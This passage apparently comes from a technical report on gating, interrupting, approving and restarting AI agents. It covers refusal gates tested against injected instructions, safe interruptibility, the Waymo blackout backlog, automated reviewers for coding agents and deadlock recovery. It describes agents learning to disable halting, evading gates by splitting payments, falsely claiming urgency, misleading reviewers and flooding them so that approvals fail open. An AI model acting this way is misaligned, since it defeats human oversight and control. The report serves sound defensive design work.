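Suppose two agents each take two steps. Without a gate, they behave identically: the first step is harmful 20% of the time and the second is always harmless. The gate can't distinguish harmful steps from harmless ones, so it must always refuse the first step to prevent all harm. After the refusal, one agent always proposes a harmless second step, but the other proposes a harmful one half the time, so the gate must refuse that agent's second step too. On average, the gate refuses 0.8 harmless steps per run with the first agent and 1.3 with the second. Testing the agents without the gate could not have revealed this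 difference.

Ray also ran a small agent 949 times under each of three conditions, while attackers' instructions tried to divert it from its tasks.

| Gate | Calls refused | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45 | 25.4% |
| Judge with 3 billion parameters | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |
| Judge with 7 billion parameters | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |

In a separate comparison of 389 matched tasks, 29 attacks succeeded only without the 7-billion-parameter judge and 22 succeeded only with it, a net reduction of 7. A company that counted only the 29 prevented attacks would greatly overestimate the benefit. For the stricter judge, the figures were 34 and 5. Ray recommends that anyone reporting on a gate run the same tasks with and without it, and state whether the agent can see the refusals.

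Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026), in *OSGUARD*, found a similar gap between judging actions and improving results. Their best gate classified 79.9% of individual computer actions correctly. But on 45 tasks with hazards in the surroundings, such as unrelated files that a careless agent might delete, the agent completed 62.2% safely with or without the gate. The gate made one unsafe run safe and halted another, but it also halted a run that had been safe without it. Feedback is probably not the whole explanation, since the gate judged only half of the individual actions from such tasks correctly.

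### What agents learn from being stopped

Stopping an agent that learns from experience can affect how it behaves in later runs. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) examines how reinforcement learning can produce agents that neither prevent nor seek interruptions.

Suppose a short route is worth 10 points, but in half of all runs a person halts the agent on it, and it then scores nothing. A longer route is worth 8 points and passes a button that disables the halting. An agent that averages the points it actually receives values the short route at 5, so it learns to take the longer route and press the button. An agent that values each step by the best action that could follow ignores the forced halt, so it still values the short route at 10 and takes it.

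The learning method Q-learning works in the second way, and Orseau and Armstrong proved that it is already safely interruptible. A related method, Sarsa, learns from the actions actually taken, but they showed that a simple change makes it safely interruptible too. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned the problem into a test with a similar button. It lists both Sarsa and policy-gradient methods as unsafe unless modified. This matters today because developers commonly use policy-gradient methods to train language models.

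When several agents are learning, one can also learn from interruptions of the others. If people often halt one robot in an aisle, a second robot may learn to avoid that aisle. El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) defined safe interruptibility for such groups in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In their model, the probability that an interruption overrides the agent's choice rises towards 1 during training, so the agent can explore early on but eventually responds every time. They found that agents that learn separately must also detect interruptions and leave the affected experiences out of their learning.

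Most language-model agents don't update their models while they work, so what they learn from a refusal usually lasts only for the current run. But a developer may train the next model on records of past runs. If that training rewards finished tasks and treats every refusal as a failure, the model could learn to avoid the gate, for example by splitting a large payment into smaller ones. Excluding every run with a refusal would remove that lesson, but the model would also get no practice at responding well to refusals. It is probably better to keep those runs and reward the agent for taking a permitted route or handing the case over.

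### What a refusal should contain

A useful refusal gives the agent a reason, a permitted next step, a limit on retries and a way to reach a person. A refusal of the heater payment might look like this.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Reason | The order needs a finance approval, and the approval system has no record of one |
| Permitted next step | Release the budget reservation, then request a review |
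| Retry limit | Two more proposals for this payment, in any form |
| Escalation | After that, the case goes to the finance reviewer, and the agent may still cancel the order |

The reason for a refusal should refer to evidence that the agent can't make up. If a gate accepts any claim of urgency, telling the agent that urgent orders are exempt encourages it to claim urgency falsely. LEANGUARD avoids this by checking approvals against trusted records instead of the agent's account. A reason can also reveal a payment limit, which the agent could get around by splitting the payment. Ray shows that a gate can prevent this by capping the total paid to each recipient in a day.

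The next step suggested in a refusal should be a specific call that the gate would allow at that moment. If there isn't one, the refusal should state that the agent can't complete the task, so that it stops looking for a way to do so. Releasing resources and running approved compensating actions should not count towards the retry limit.

The limit should apply to everything the agent tries for the same purpose. A rule against making the same call twice in a row would not have caught the agent that rotated through three lookups. But a limit that is too low gives an honest agent no chance to correct a mistake. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) allowed two retries with feedback. Its gate rescued 30 of 151 tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 had failed, and wrongly blocked only 2 of the 429 that the model had passed. The paper didn't compare different limits, so two retries is a reasonable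 starting point but hasn't been shown to be the best limit.

What the system does when retries run out matters as much as how many it allows. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan also allowed two retries, then ended the run. In the purchasing example, that could leave the budget reserved and the supplier unpaid. Naik and colleagues instead blocked the call permanently and alerted a person, who received the full history and all the feedback. That is better for the dependents, as long as the alert doesn't sit unread.

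## Keeping human approval from becoming the bottleneck

When a gate hands a case to a person, the agent and its dependents wait until that person answers. A single question rarely causes much delay, but if hundreds of agents hit the same problem at once, each waits while the staff deal with the others. This happened to Waymo's robotaxis in San Francisco in December 2025.

### The San Francisco blackout

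On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut off power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car also asks the company's remote assistance staff to confirm that it can go. In *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days after the blackout, Waymo explains that it introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and that they had worked in smaller outages. This time the cars sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and they waited for answers where they were, some of them in junctions or traffic lanes.

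Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they also stopped often. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that officials at a city hearing in March cited company data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more. Both KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a summary by SFCTA, the county transportation authority, describe these as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. But one car could account for several stoppages, and 1,500 cars would be half of the roughly 3,000 that Waymo runs nationwide. The number of different cars that stopped is not public.

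People had to move more than 60 cars. Waymo told KQED that its crews and tow trucks retrieved 62 and first responders moved two, while SFCTA counts at least 63 retrievals. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one spent 53 minutes on hold. The surge in requests from Waymo's cars had blocked streets. Waymo said the surge had also slowed its answers on the hotline, which delayed the people trying to clear those streets.

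As the outage went on, Waymo paused its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had asked the company to take its cars off the streets. If the waiting cars could pull over when told to, they could perhaps have done so on their own much earlier. They would then have been closer to a proper minimal risk condition than they were in a traffic lane.

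At the hearing, city officials called Waymo's responses unacceptably slow and unreliable. Firefighters can ask a remote operator to move a stalled car, but they can't always get through, and the operator can't always move it. Myrna Melgar, a member of the city's governing board, told KQED that Waymo's support was adequate for everyday use but not for disasters.

Waymo apologised and described several changes. It can now tell the whole fleet about a regional outage, so that cars at dark traffic lights don't need to request confirmation. It has also revised its plans for power cuts, given hotline staff more training, improved its staffing for major incidents and set up a way to prioritise operational problems.

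Waymo declined to tell the hearing how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many remote staff it had for each car in operation, or when it would have more capacity. KQED reports that Waymo employs 70 remote operators for its national fleet, or one for about 43 cars, but not how many were on duty during the blackout. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reports that in January the company had refused to give state regulators the number of stalled cars or a timeline, citing trade secrets. Markey (2026), a US senator who questioned seven developers of driverless cars, reports that they also refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene.

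Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether Waymo had too few staff or managed the requests badly. Smith, speculating from experience of the wider industry, suggested that poor systems for ranking and assigning requests can make delays grow well beyond what a staff shortage would cause.

### How a backlog builds up

A calculation shows how quickly a queue can grow. All the numbers except the 70 staff are assumptions. Suppose all 70 are on duty and each request takes 30 seconds, so together they can answer 140 a minute. During a blackout, cars send 200 requests a minute for half an hour, then 80 a minute.

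| Minutes since the start | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None |
| 10 | 600 | 4 minutes |
| 30 | 1,800 | 13 minutes |
| 45 | 900 | 6 minutes |
| 60 | 0 | None |

The backlog grows by 60 requests a minute until it reaches 1,800. A car that sends a request at that point waits about 13 minutes (1,800 / 140) for the staff to answer the requests ahead of it. The backlog then shrinks by 60 a minute, so it takes another half hour to clear. Together, the cars spend 900 hours waiting.

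Over the full hour, the cars send 8,400 requests, exactly as many as the staff can answer. A manager who looked only at the hourly total would conclude that there were just enough staff.

Averages are even more misleading over longer periods. If each of 3,000 cars normally sends one request an hour, the staff receive an average of 50 a minute. As long as the requests are unrelated, the number will rarely exceed 80, well within a capacity of 140. But a blackout affects many cars at once. If 800 of them are in the affected city and each now sends a request every five minutes, they alone send 160 a minute. The rest of the fleet brings the total to about 200.

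Cars stuck behind a halted car may also ask for help. Suppose that, once the surge is over, every ten requests lead to three more. The 80 original requests a minute then lead to 24 more, which lead to about seven more, and so on, for a total of about 114. The backlog takes 70 minutes to clear instead of 30. If every ten requests led to five more, the total would be 160 a minute. That is more than the staff can handle, so the backlog would keep growing after the surge until someone took cars off the streets or let them proceed without asking.

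Waiting can also turn a simple question into a bigger job. A remote operator can answer a car's question in seconds but can't move the car once its battery is flat. In July 2026, Waymo cars idling in holiday traffic in San Francisco ran out of battery and blocked the road for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*).

In the example, the company could prevent the backlog either by cutting requests by 30% or by putting 30 more people on duty, who would have little to do on most days. Waymo is trying to cut requests with its message to the fleet, which works faster than hiring.

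### Answering the most urgent requests first

Ranking requests changes who waits, but it doesn't reduce the backlog. Suppose a fifth of the requests come from cars blocking a junction, and the staff always answer those first. They never receive more than 40 of these a minute, so a blocking car gets an answer almost immediately instead of waiting up to 13 minutes. At the end of the surge, 1,800 other cars are still waiting, and a new request from a car that blocks nobody takes about 14.5 minutes instead of 13.

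A reviewer can rank software agents' requests by how many parties are waiting on each one, while also considering how long each review will take.

| Request | Time to review | Parties waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Draft contract | 20 minutes | 1 |
| Heater payment | 5 minutes | 4 |
| Database repair | 10 minutes | 6 |

If the reviewer takes the requests in the order listed, the parties wait a total of 330 minutes. Ranking the requests by the number of parties waiting, from most to fewest, cuts the total to 155. The best order is the heater payment, then the repair, then the contract, for a total of 145. The platform finds this order by dividing the number of parties waiting on each request by its review time and putting the highest result first. Reviewing the payment before the repair delays six parties by five minutes, while the opposite order would delay four parties by ten.

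The count of dependents should include indirect ones and come from the platform's wait-for graph, not from the agent's own report. Some dependents should also count for more than others, just as an ambulance stuck behind a stopped car matters more than ten commuters.

A strict ranking could starve the draft contract. The platform can prevent this by raising a request's priority the longer it waits.

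Some requests should have their own staff. During the blackout, a surge in requests from Waymo's cars slowed its hotline for first responders. California law now requires companies to answer such hotlines within 30 seconds. If a few people answer only the hotline, requests from cars can't take up their time.

### Asking once for many actions

Reviewers can also save time by approving several actions together. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that replace step-by-step prompts with a single decision about a plan. Devin, a coding agent, asks for approval of its plan and later of the finished code.

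Approving all the steps of a task together saves time mostly because the reviewer reads the background only once. If a reviewer needs four minutes to understand a purchase and half a minute to judge each of its six steps, separate approvals take 27 minutes and a single approval takes seven. The agent also stops once instead of six times, so anything that depends on it is delayed less often.

People may look at plans more carefully too. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. But a user who rejects a plan may just prefer a different approach, so the figures don't show that people catch more dangerous actions when they review plans.

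A reviewer can also miss a bad step among several good ones in a plan, and agents often change their plans as they work. Approval should cover only actions that match the plan, so the agent should ask again before doing anything else. Batching unrelated requests delays the first one until the batch is full.

### Deciding before the problem arises

When a company can foresee a problem, such as a power cut or a storm, people can decide what to do before any agent has to stop. Waymo's message about a regional outage works this way, with one company decision replacing thousands of requests from cars.

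But if that decision is wrong, every car that receives it may make the same mistake. Such an approval should therefore apply only to a particular area, expire after a set time and be easy to withdraw. The company also needs evidence that the cars can manage without help. The 7,000 dark signals that Waymo's cars crossed are only weak evidence, because the company hasn't disclosed how many of those crossings followed a confirmation from staff.

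A company can also decide in advance when to stop. Waymo paused its San Francisco service on 18 November 2026 after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026). Five days later, with more storms on the way, it paused all service in the city before they arrived, according to *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026). The early pause left passengers without rides indefinitely, but it didn't leave any cars stranded in the water. Pausing early is like stopping the purchasing agent before it reserves the budget.

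Approval in advance saves time only if the people who write the rules are willing to decide then, instead of having the agent ask each time. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people with no professional software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action, a second relied on an automated reviewer, and a third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

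The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9. But people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. The rules didn't reliably save time once the time needed to write them was included. The group with rules also blocked 20 percentage points less of the unwanted behaviour than people who approved each action, and 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer. Users had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead under the rules when asked, and the other 15 had run automatically.

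The three designs differed in several ways, so the study doesn't show exactly why the rules did worse. It does suggest that general categories such as "spend money" are too broad for people to decide on in advance. A narrower rule is easier to commit to. For the rest of the month, for example, the finance reviewer might let the purchasing agent pay up to 5% more than the approved price if the supplier raises it.

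### How coding agents moved away from prompts

Companies that make coding agents have published the most data on approval. These agents ask developers for permission to run commands, sometimes hundreds of times in a session. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that developers approved 93% of Claude Code's requests, and by August 2026 the company put the figure at 97%. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that developers were careless.

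Anthropic tested whether people would notice a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The share who refused fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were working in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than at work. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make automated review the default.

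Other studies suggest that frequent prompts wear people down. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. Repeated approval may therefore reflect fatigue, so a company shouldn't automatically turn it into a standing rule. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports about agents and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off.

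In 2026, three large developers replaced most approval prompts with a second model that reviews the agent's riskier actions. The table shows how often a person still has to step in.

| Tool | What the automated reviewer does | When a person steps in |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Blocks risky actions and lets the agent look for another way | After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, or when the agent itself asks |
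| Codex, from OpenAI | Approves about 99% of the actions it reviews | About 200 times less often than with manual approval |
| Cursor | Blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews | At least once in about 7% of chats |

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the change at OpenAI with 10,000 actions. The agent took 9,280 of them inside a sandbox, a walled-off area where it can work freely. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person under the old system. The automated reviewer approved 713 of these and refused seven. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and only three questions reached a person. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) describes a similar arrangement at Cursor, where the reviewer explains each block to the agent so that it can try a narrower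 action.

Automated reviewers also make mistakes. In an earlier test, Anthropic's reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. The company still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems. Trębacz and colleagues found that attackers could mislead OpenAI's reviewer. A weakness in a reviewer also affects every agent that relies on it, so it is a shared cause of failure, like the blackout.

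With fewer prompts, reviewers have more time for each one, but a company should check that they use it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. It also recommends testing their attention with proposals that contain a deliberate error, and having the system block those proposals even if a reviewer approves them.

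### How long agents wait, and what it costs

In *TraceLab* (2026), a study of its authors' own use of Claude Code and Codex, waiting for a person took up 92.3% of session time. The median wait was 1.4 minutes, but one in ten lasted more than 20.6 minutes and one in a hundred more than 13.9 hours. Each wait is the gap before the person's next message, so it can include time when the developer was reading the results or had gone home.

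Delays within a task were much shorter. SyFI TraceLab, the project's public website, compares how long each Codex action took overall with how long the command ran. The difference, which includes any wait for approval, had a median of 0.16 seconds and was at most 10.2 seconds in 99% of cases. Long waits for approval were therefore rare in these records, though they don't show how many actions needed approval.

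Waiting is expensive even if the agent holds no locks. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) examined 35,037 sessions of a coding agent in everyday use. The median session was active for only 20% of its lifetime, and most idle periods lasted between one and ten minutes. Some were waits for approval, and others for new instructions or another agent. Each session kept its sandbox the whole time. The service also discarded the model's stored work on a conversation after five minutes, so it often had to process the conversation again. This reprocessing accounted for an estimated 31.5% of the total cost.

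A paused agent can also slow down agents that share only a processor with it. Choi and Joshi (2026), in *Adaptive KV Retention for LLM Agents at Human-Approval Timescales*, kept the stored work of 72 paused agents in the memory of the graphics processors that run the model. Active agents then completed 41% fewer requests. Discarding the stored work avoided this slowdown. A resuming agent then took about 0.7 seconds to produce its first output, ten times as long as when its work was kept, but nobody would notice the difference after a wait of several minutes.

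Choi and Joshi recommend moving the stored work to the computer's ordinary memory, and discarding it if that memory fills up. They used artificial waiting times averaging 30 minutes because they had no records from a real service. For longer waits, a platform can save the agent's state and stop running the agent. Cloudflare, a cloud company, offers an approval gate that can wait this way for months. Saving the state doesn't release the agent's reservations, so the platform has to release them separately.

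### What to do when nobody answers

Sometimes a reviewer never answers, because they are ill or have missed the message. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of decisions for people who build the software around agents, lists three ways to handle this: refuse the request after a time limit, wait indefinitely, or wait indefinitely but send a reminder. Four of the five tools that Joshi tested wait indefinitely. Joshi argues that software should never answer for a person who is present, but should refuse at once if nobody is there to ask.

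Waiting indefinitely for approval may suit a developer whose agent holds nothing that others need. If others depend on the agent, the builder should set a time limit and choose what happens when it runs out. The system can refuse the action (fail-closed), allow it (fail-open), pass the question to someone else, or take a safe but limited action.

| Default | When it fits | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
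| Refuse | The action could do serious or permanent harm, and the agent can let go of what it holds | Dependents wait longer, or work stays half done |
| Allow | The company can easily reverse the action, and delay would do more harm | Bad actions go through whenever reviewers are busy |
| Escalate | Another person has the authority, the knowledge and the time to decide | That person doesn't answer either |
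| Take a limited action | Both stopping and carrying on could do serious harm | The limited action is less safe than it seemed |

Whether to refuse an action by default, allow it or send it to another reviewer depends on the same comparison of harms as the decision to block an action. If the company can't get its money back from the heater supplier, it should refuse the payment by default. If the purchasing agent is only sending a colleague the expected delivery date, it can go ahead. An order that the supplier will cancel tomorrow should go to a second finance reviewer.

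When a robotaxi asks to cross an intersection where the traffic light is out, refusing leaves the car in the road and approving automatically could cause a crash. Passing the question to a supervisor doesn't help much if a thousand other cars are doing the same. The remaining option is a limited action, such as pulling over at the next place where the car won't block anyone. The car must be able to do this without assistance and start before its battery runs too low. The purchasing agent can also take a limited action, by releasing the budget and asking the supplier to hold the order.

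A fail-open default, which approves a request automatically when the time limit expires, lets an agent get around review by sending enough requests to keep the reviewer busy until then. The builder should therefore list in advance which actions the system may approve by default, and limit how many requests each agent can have open.

The time limit should depend on how long reviewers usually take and when the harm begins. If approvals followed the same pattern as the waits in *TraceLab*, about one in ten would exceed a 20-minute limit. That is a reasonable point for a reminder, but probably too early for a refusal. For the heater payment, the platform could respond in stages:

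1. After 5 minutes, it releases the budget so that the shipping agent can use it.
2. After 20 minutes, it reminds the reviewer and alerts a second one.
3. An hour before the supplier's deadline for free cancellation, it refuses the payment and cancels the order.

When time runs out, the platform should tell the agent that nobody made a decision. Otherwise the agent may treat the refusal as a judgment on the purchase and look for another supplier. If the reviewer clicks "approve" after the platform has cancelled the order, the payment must not go through. Joshi recommends giving each request its own number and rejecting any answer to a closed request.

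If nobody is available to take over after repeated blocks, Claude Code ends its run rather than waiting forever. Automated reviewers also need a default, because if the service running them fails, every agent that depends on it will be stuck waiting at once.

### When two reviewers wait for each other

A queue eventually moves if the staff keep answering, but two reviewers can block each other permanently. Suppose the heaters connect to the company's computer network, so the order needs both a security check and finance approval.

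1. The finance reviewer won't approve the order without a report on the supplier from a vetting agent.
2. The vetting agent can't write the report until a security reviewer lets it send the supplier a confidential questionnaire.
3. The security reviewer won't release the questionnaire without an order number from the purchasing agent.
4. The purchasing agent can't issue an order number until the finance reviewer approves the order.

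Each rule is sensible by itself, but together they cause a deadlock. If either reviewer approved, the other would soon receive the missing item. Neither appears to be late, because both have read their requests and are waiting for information. Sending a reminder or hiring more reviewers wouldn't help, nor would passing the case to another finance reviewer who had to follow the same rule.

A time limit that ends in refusal would end the deadlock, but the company would still have no heaters. A better solution is to split one of the approvals. The finance reviewer could allow the purchasing agent to issue an order number but withhold permission to pay until the report arrives. The security reviewer would then release the questionnaire, and the vetting agent could finish its work.

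The company can prevent the problem by putting its approvals in a fixed order, as programmers do with locks. If security comes before finance, the security reviewer cannot require anything that exists only after finance has approved. The reviewer could accept the supplier's written offer instead of the order number. If approvals still end up waiting on each other in a way nobody foresaw, a manager responsible for both departments needs the authority to waive a requirement.

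That manager first has to find out about the deadlock. The platform could require any reviewer who postpones a decision to name what is missing and who can provide it. It could then add an arrow to the wait-for graph and alert the manager when the arrows form a circle.

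## Detecting a stall, restarting, and testing the whole procedure

To detect a deadlock so that it can be broken, a platform can record which agents are waiting for which others and search this wait-for graph for cycles while the agents work.

### Searching for circles

*SyncPlan* (You, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for characters in video games. A language model writes a list of actions for each character, which can include waiting until another character has started or finished a particular step. The software adds an arrow to the graph when such a wait begins and removes it when the wait ends. Before adding an arrow from A to B, it follows the existing arrows from B. If they lead back to A, the new wait would close a circle, so the software has the model write a new plan. The search is fast enough to run at every frame of the game because each character usually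 waits for at most one other.

In the purchasing example, a platform with this check would find the circle as soon as the last of the three waits began, if it had recorded the reviewer's wait for the shipping report. It could then tell the reviewer that releasing the budget would let the report go ahead.

The search finds only circles of agents waiting for each other. It misses an agent waiting for something in its surroundings, such as a pot that nobody has filled, and waits that go on too long. SyncPlan completed 96.1% of tasks in a two-player kitchen game and 86.3% in a battle game with up to five characters, compared with at most 91.3% and 71.4% for earlier systems based on language models. These scores don't show how much the deadlock search contributed, because You et al. never ran the system without it.

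If the agents belong to different companies, no single platform has the whole graph of waits. For example, the shipping agent might run on a contractor's platform while the reviewer uses a separate approval tool. In 1983, Chandy, Misra and Haas published a method that finds circular waits by passing short messages, called probes, from each waiting party to the one it is waiting for. Each probe names its sender, its receiver and the party that began the search.

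1. The shipping agent is waiting for the purchasing agent, so the contractor's platform sends a probe to the company's platform.
2. The company's platform would discard the probe if the purchasing agent were working. Because the agent is paused, the platform notes that it has handled this search and sends a probe on to the approval tool.
3. The approval tool finds that the reviewer is waiting for the shipping agent, and sends a probe to the contractor's platform.
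4. The search has come back to the party that began it, so there is a circle.

Each platform's note keeps probes from circulating forever. None of the three has to reveal its full list of waits, but all must take part. A paused agent can't forward a probe, so its platform must do it. The approval tool can help only if the reviewer has recorded what is missing. If no probe returns, either there is no deadlock or somebody failed to pass the probe on.

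A returning probe can also give a false alarm. One party may have stopped waiting while the probe was travelling, or may be able to get what it needs from someone outside the circle. The platform should rule out both before it aborts anything.

A time limit is simpler because it needs no graph, but it can't distinguish a slow party from a stuck one. Suppose a platform handles 1,000 waits a day, one of which is a deadlock. If 1% of the healthy waits last more than ten minutes, a ten-minute limit raises about ten false alarms for each real one. If 0.1% last more than two hours, a two-hour limit raises about one false alarm a day, but the deadlocked agents lose two hours. A builder can combine the methods by having a short limit start a search for circles in the graph and a longer one alert a person. The longer limit matters because the graph may omit some waits, such as a wait for a supplier's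 reply.

### Why stalled approvals raise no alarm

When two reviewers were waiting for each other over the networked heaters, everyone involved would have had an ordinary status.

| Party | Status | Why it looks normal |
|---|---|---|
| Finance reviewer | Waiting for the supplier report | The reviewer replied promptly and named what was missing |
| Vetting agent | Waiting for approval | A gate is supposed to hold the questionnaire |
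| Security reviewer | Returned for more information | The approval tool counts the request as answered |
| Purchasing agent | Waiting for approval | Large orders always need approval |

Monitoring software usually raises an alarm when a program crashes, reports an error or misses a deadline, but none of these has happened in this stall. The deadline may never pass, because some approval tools restart the clock whenever a reviewer asks a question. If the limit is two days and a reviewer asks a question every day, the order can wait for months without missing the deadline.

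The company therefore needs one timer for the whole order, which starts when someone requests the heaters and stops only when the company has paid for them or cancelled the order. If nine orders in ten finish within three days, an alert on the fourth day would catch this deadlock. It would also catch livelock and starvation, which a search for circular waits can miss.

### Choosing what to abort

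Removing one party from a circle helps only if the others then get what they were waiting for. The purchasing example shows the difference.

| Repair | Who can continue | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Release the paused agent's budget reservation | The shipping agent, then the reviewer | The purchasing agent has to reserve the budget again |
| Abort the shipping agent | Nobody, because the reviewer still needs its report | The company has lost the shipping agent's work |
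| Waive the rule that requires the report | The reviewer, and the others after the decision | The reviewer decides without the delivery cost |
| Resume the purchasing agent | Everyone | The payment goes out before the review |

Aborting the shipping agent removes it from the graph but leaves the reviewer stuck, because the reviewer is waiting for a message that the shipping agent will now never send. Aborting an agent helps when others are waiting for a lock it holds, because the abort frees the lock for the next one.

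Resuming the purchasing agent would end the deadlock fastest, but it would also cancel the intervention. Recovery software should therefore not be able to lift a pause. Releasing the reservation is the best repair here because it leaves the agent paused.

If several repairs would work, the platform can choose the one with the smallest total of lost work and effort to compensate for what the aborted agent has already done. For example, if three agents are in a circle, each waiting for a lock that the next one holds, aborting any of them would break the circle, so the platform can abort the one with the smallest total.

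| Agent | Work lost | Cost of compensation | Total | Earlier aborts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40 | $0 | $40 | 0 |
| B | $5 | $150 | $155 | 0 |
| C | $12 | $0 | $12 | 2 |

B has done the least work but is the most expensive to abort, because it has already taken an action that is costly to reverse. C is the cheapest to abort, but if the platform always chooses C, C may never finish. One remedy is to double an agent's cost each time the platform aborts it. C then counts as $48, so the platform aborts A instead.

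### When repairs cause another stall

Suppose two agents need both the budget and the ledger but take them in opposite orders. They deadlock, so the platform aborts both and restarts them a minute later. If they behave as before, they will deadlock again after each restart. This is a livelock, and the platform keeps it going by aborting and restarting them together. The platform can avoid the problem by aborting only one agent and restarting it after the other has finished.

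Frequent repairs can also disrupt work that was going well. You et al. compared SyncPlan, which asks for a new plan only when something seems wrong, with versions that asked for one at short fixed intervals. In a kitchen where nothing unexpected happened, SyncPlan succeeded in 96% of games, compared with 29% for one fixed interval and 18% for a shorter one. The fixed-interval versions kept replacing plans that the characters had only partly carried out. With a model that had no special training for the game, replanning at fixed intervals lowered the success rate by less than ten percentage points, so the damage depends heavily on the planner.

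Even SyncPlan's procedure has no limit on the number of new plans, and a new plan could contain the same circle as the old one. You et al. leave recovery from persistent stalls to future work. A builder should cap the number of automatic repairs, perhaps at three for each task, and then hand the case to a person, along with a record of what the platform has tried.

### Restarting in order and at the right pace

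Halted robots that block one another, like the stopped robotaxis, have to restart in order, beginning with one that has a clear path. The order matters most after an emergency stop, because a person may have to reset each robot by hand and could waste time on one that can't move yet.

The order in which software agents resume also matters. An agent that holds a resource others need should resume early, unless the platform has already released that resource. An agent that needs another agent's report can wait to resume until the report exists.

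The pace of a restart matters because agents that resume together also send their requests together. Suppose an outage pauses 60 agents, and each needs one approval when it resumes. The reviewers can answer two requests a minute, so they need at least 30 minutes however quickly the agents resume. The platform will renew each resumed agent's lease for up to ten minutes. If all 60 agents resume at once, the reviewers answer 20 requests in the first ten minutes, and the other 40 agents lose their leases and have to redo some of their work. If the platform resumes two agents a minute instead, each gets its answer almost at once and no lease expires.

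It is also safer to restart one agent alone and see whether it completes a step. If the original fault is still there, the company finds out with one agent running instead of 60.

### Resuming with outdated assumptions

A paused agent keeps its plan, but the facts behind the plan may change. Over a weekend, the supplier may raise its price, the approval may expire, or another agent may spend the budget. The token checks described earlier prevent some bad writes, but they can't detect when the agent's plan no longer makes sense.

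SyncPlan includes a small program that estimates the probability that a plan needs replacing, based on the characters and objects in the remaining steps, their current state and how they have changed over the last three frames. If the probability is above 70%, the language model writes a new plan. In the battle game, SyncPlan succeeded 86.3% of the time with this program and 71.4% without it. In a kitchen with unexpected events, such as a character dropping a plate, it succeeded 94.1% of the time with the program and 82.3% without it. The margins of error overlap for the kitchen, so the true benefit there could be much smaller. The kitchen version was also trained on the same kinds of events used in the test, so its results are weak evidence of how well it would handle changes that nobody anticipated.

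A platform for office agents could do something similar with ordinary rules. When it pauses an agent, it would save the facts that the remaining steps depend on, then check them all again before resuming. Comparing the current state with the state a moment earlier, as SyncPlan does, would miss a price that rose on Saturday and had stayed the same since. For the heaters, the saved facts would include the price, the stock, the budget, the state of the order, and the expiry dates of the approval and any idempotency keys. If something has changed, the agent should revise its plan before it acts, and the reviewer may have to approve the purchase again.

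### Interrupting web agents

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested how well agents adapt when a user changes the instructions partway through a task. They used 165 tasks on copies of five kinds of website: a forum, a site for sharing code, a map, an online shop and the software for managing a shop. Their messages to the agents were of three kinds:

- an addition, which supplied a missing requirement
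- a revision, which corrected a mistake in the original request
- a retraction, which removed a requirement that the user no longer wanted

By default, the message arrived when the agent had taken 60% of the actions it had needed in an earlier run without the message. The agent then continued from the same web page with its earlier work intact. The table compares runs in which the agent received an addition with runs in which it never did. The researchers judged both against the user's final request. All six models are now old.

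| Model | Success without the message | Success with it | Change in actions | Change in text written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% | 55% | −0.99 | +8% |
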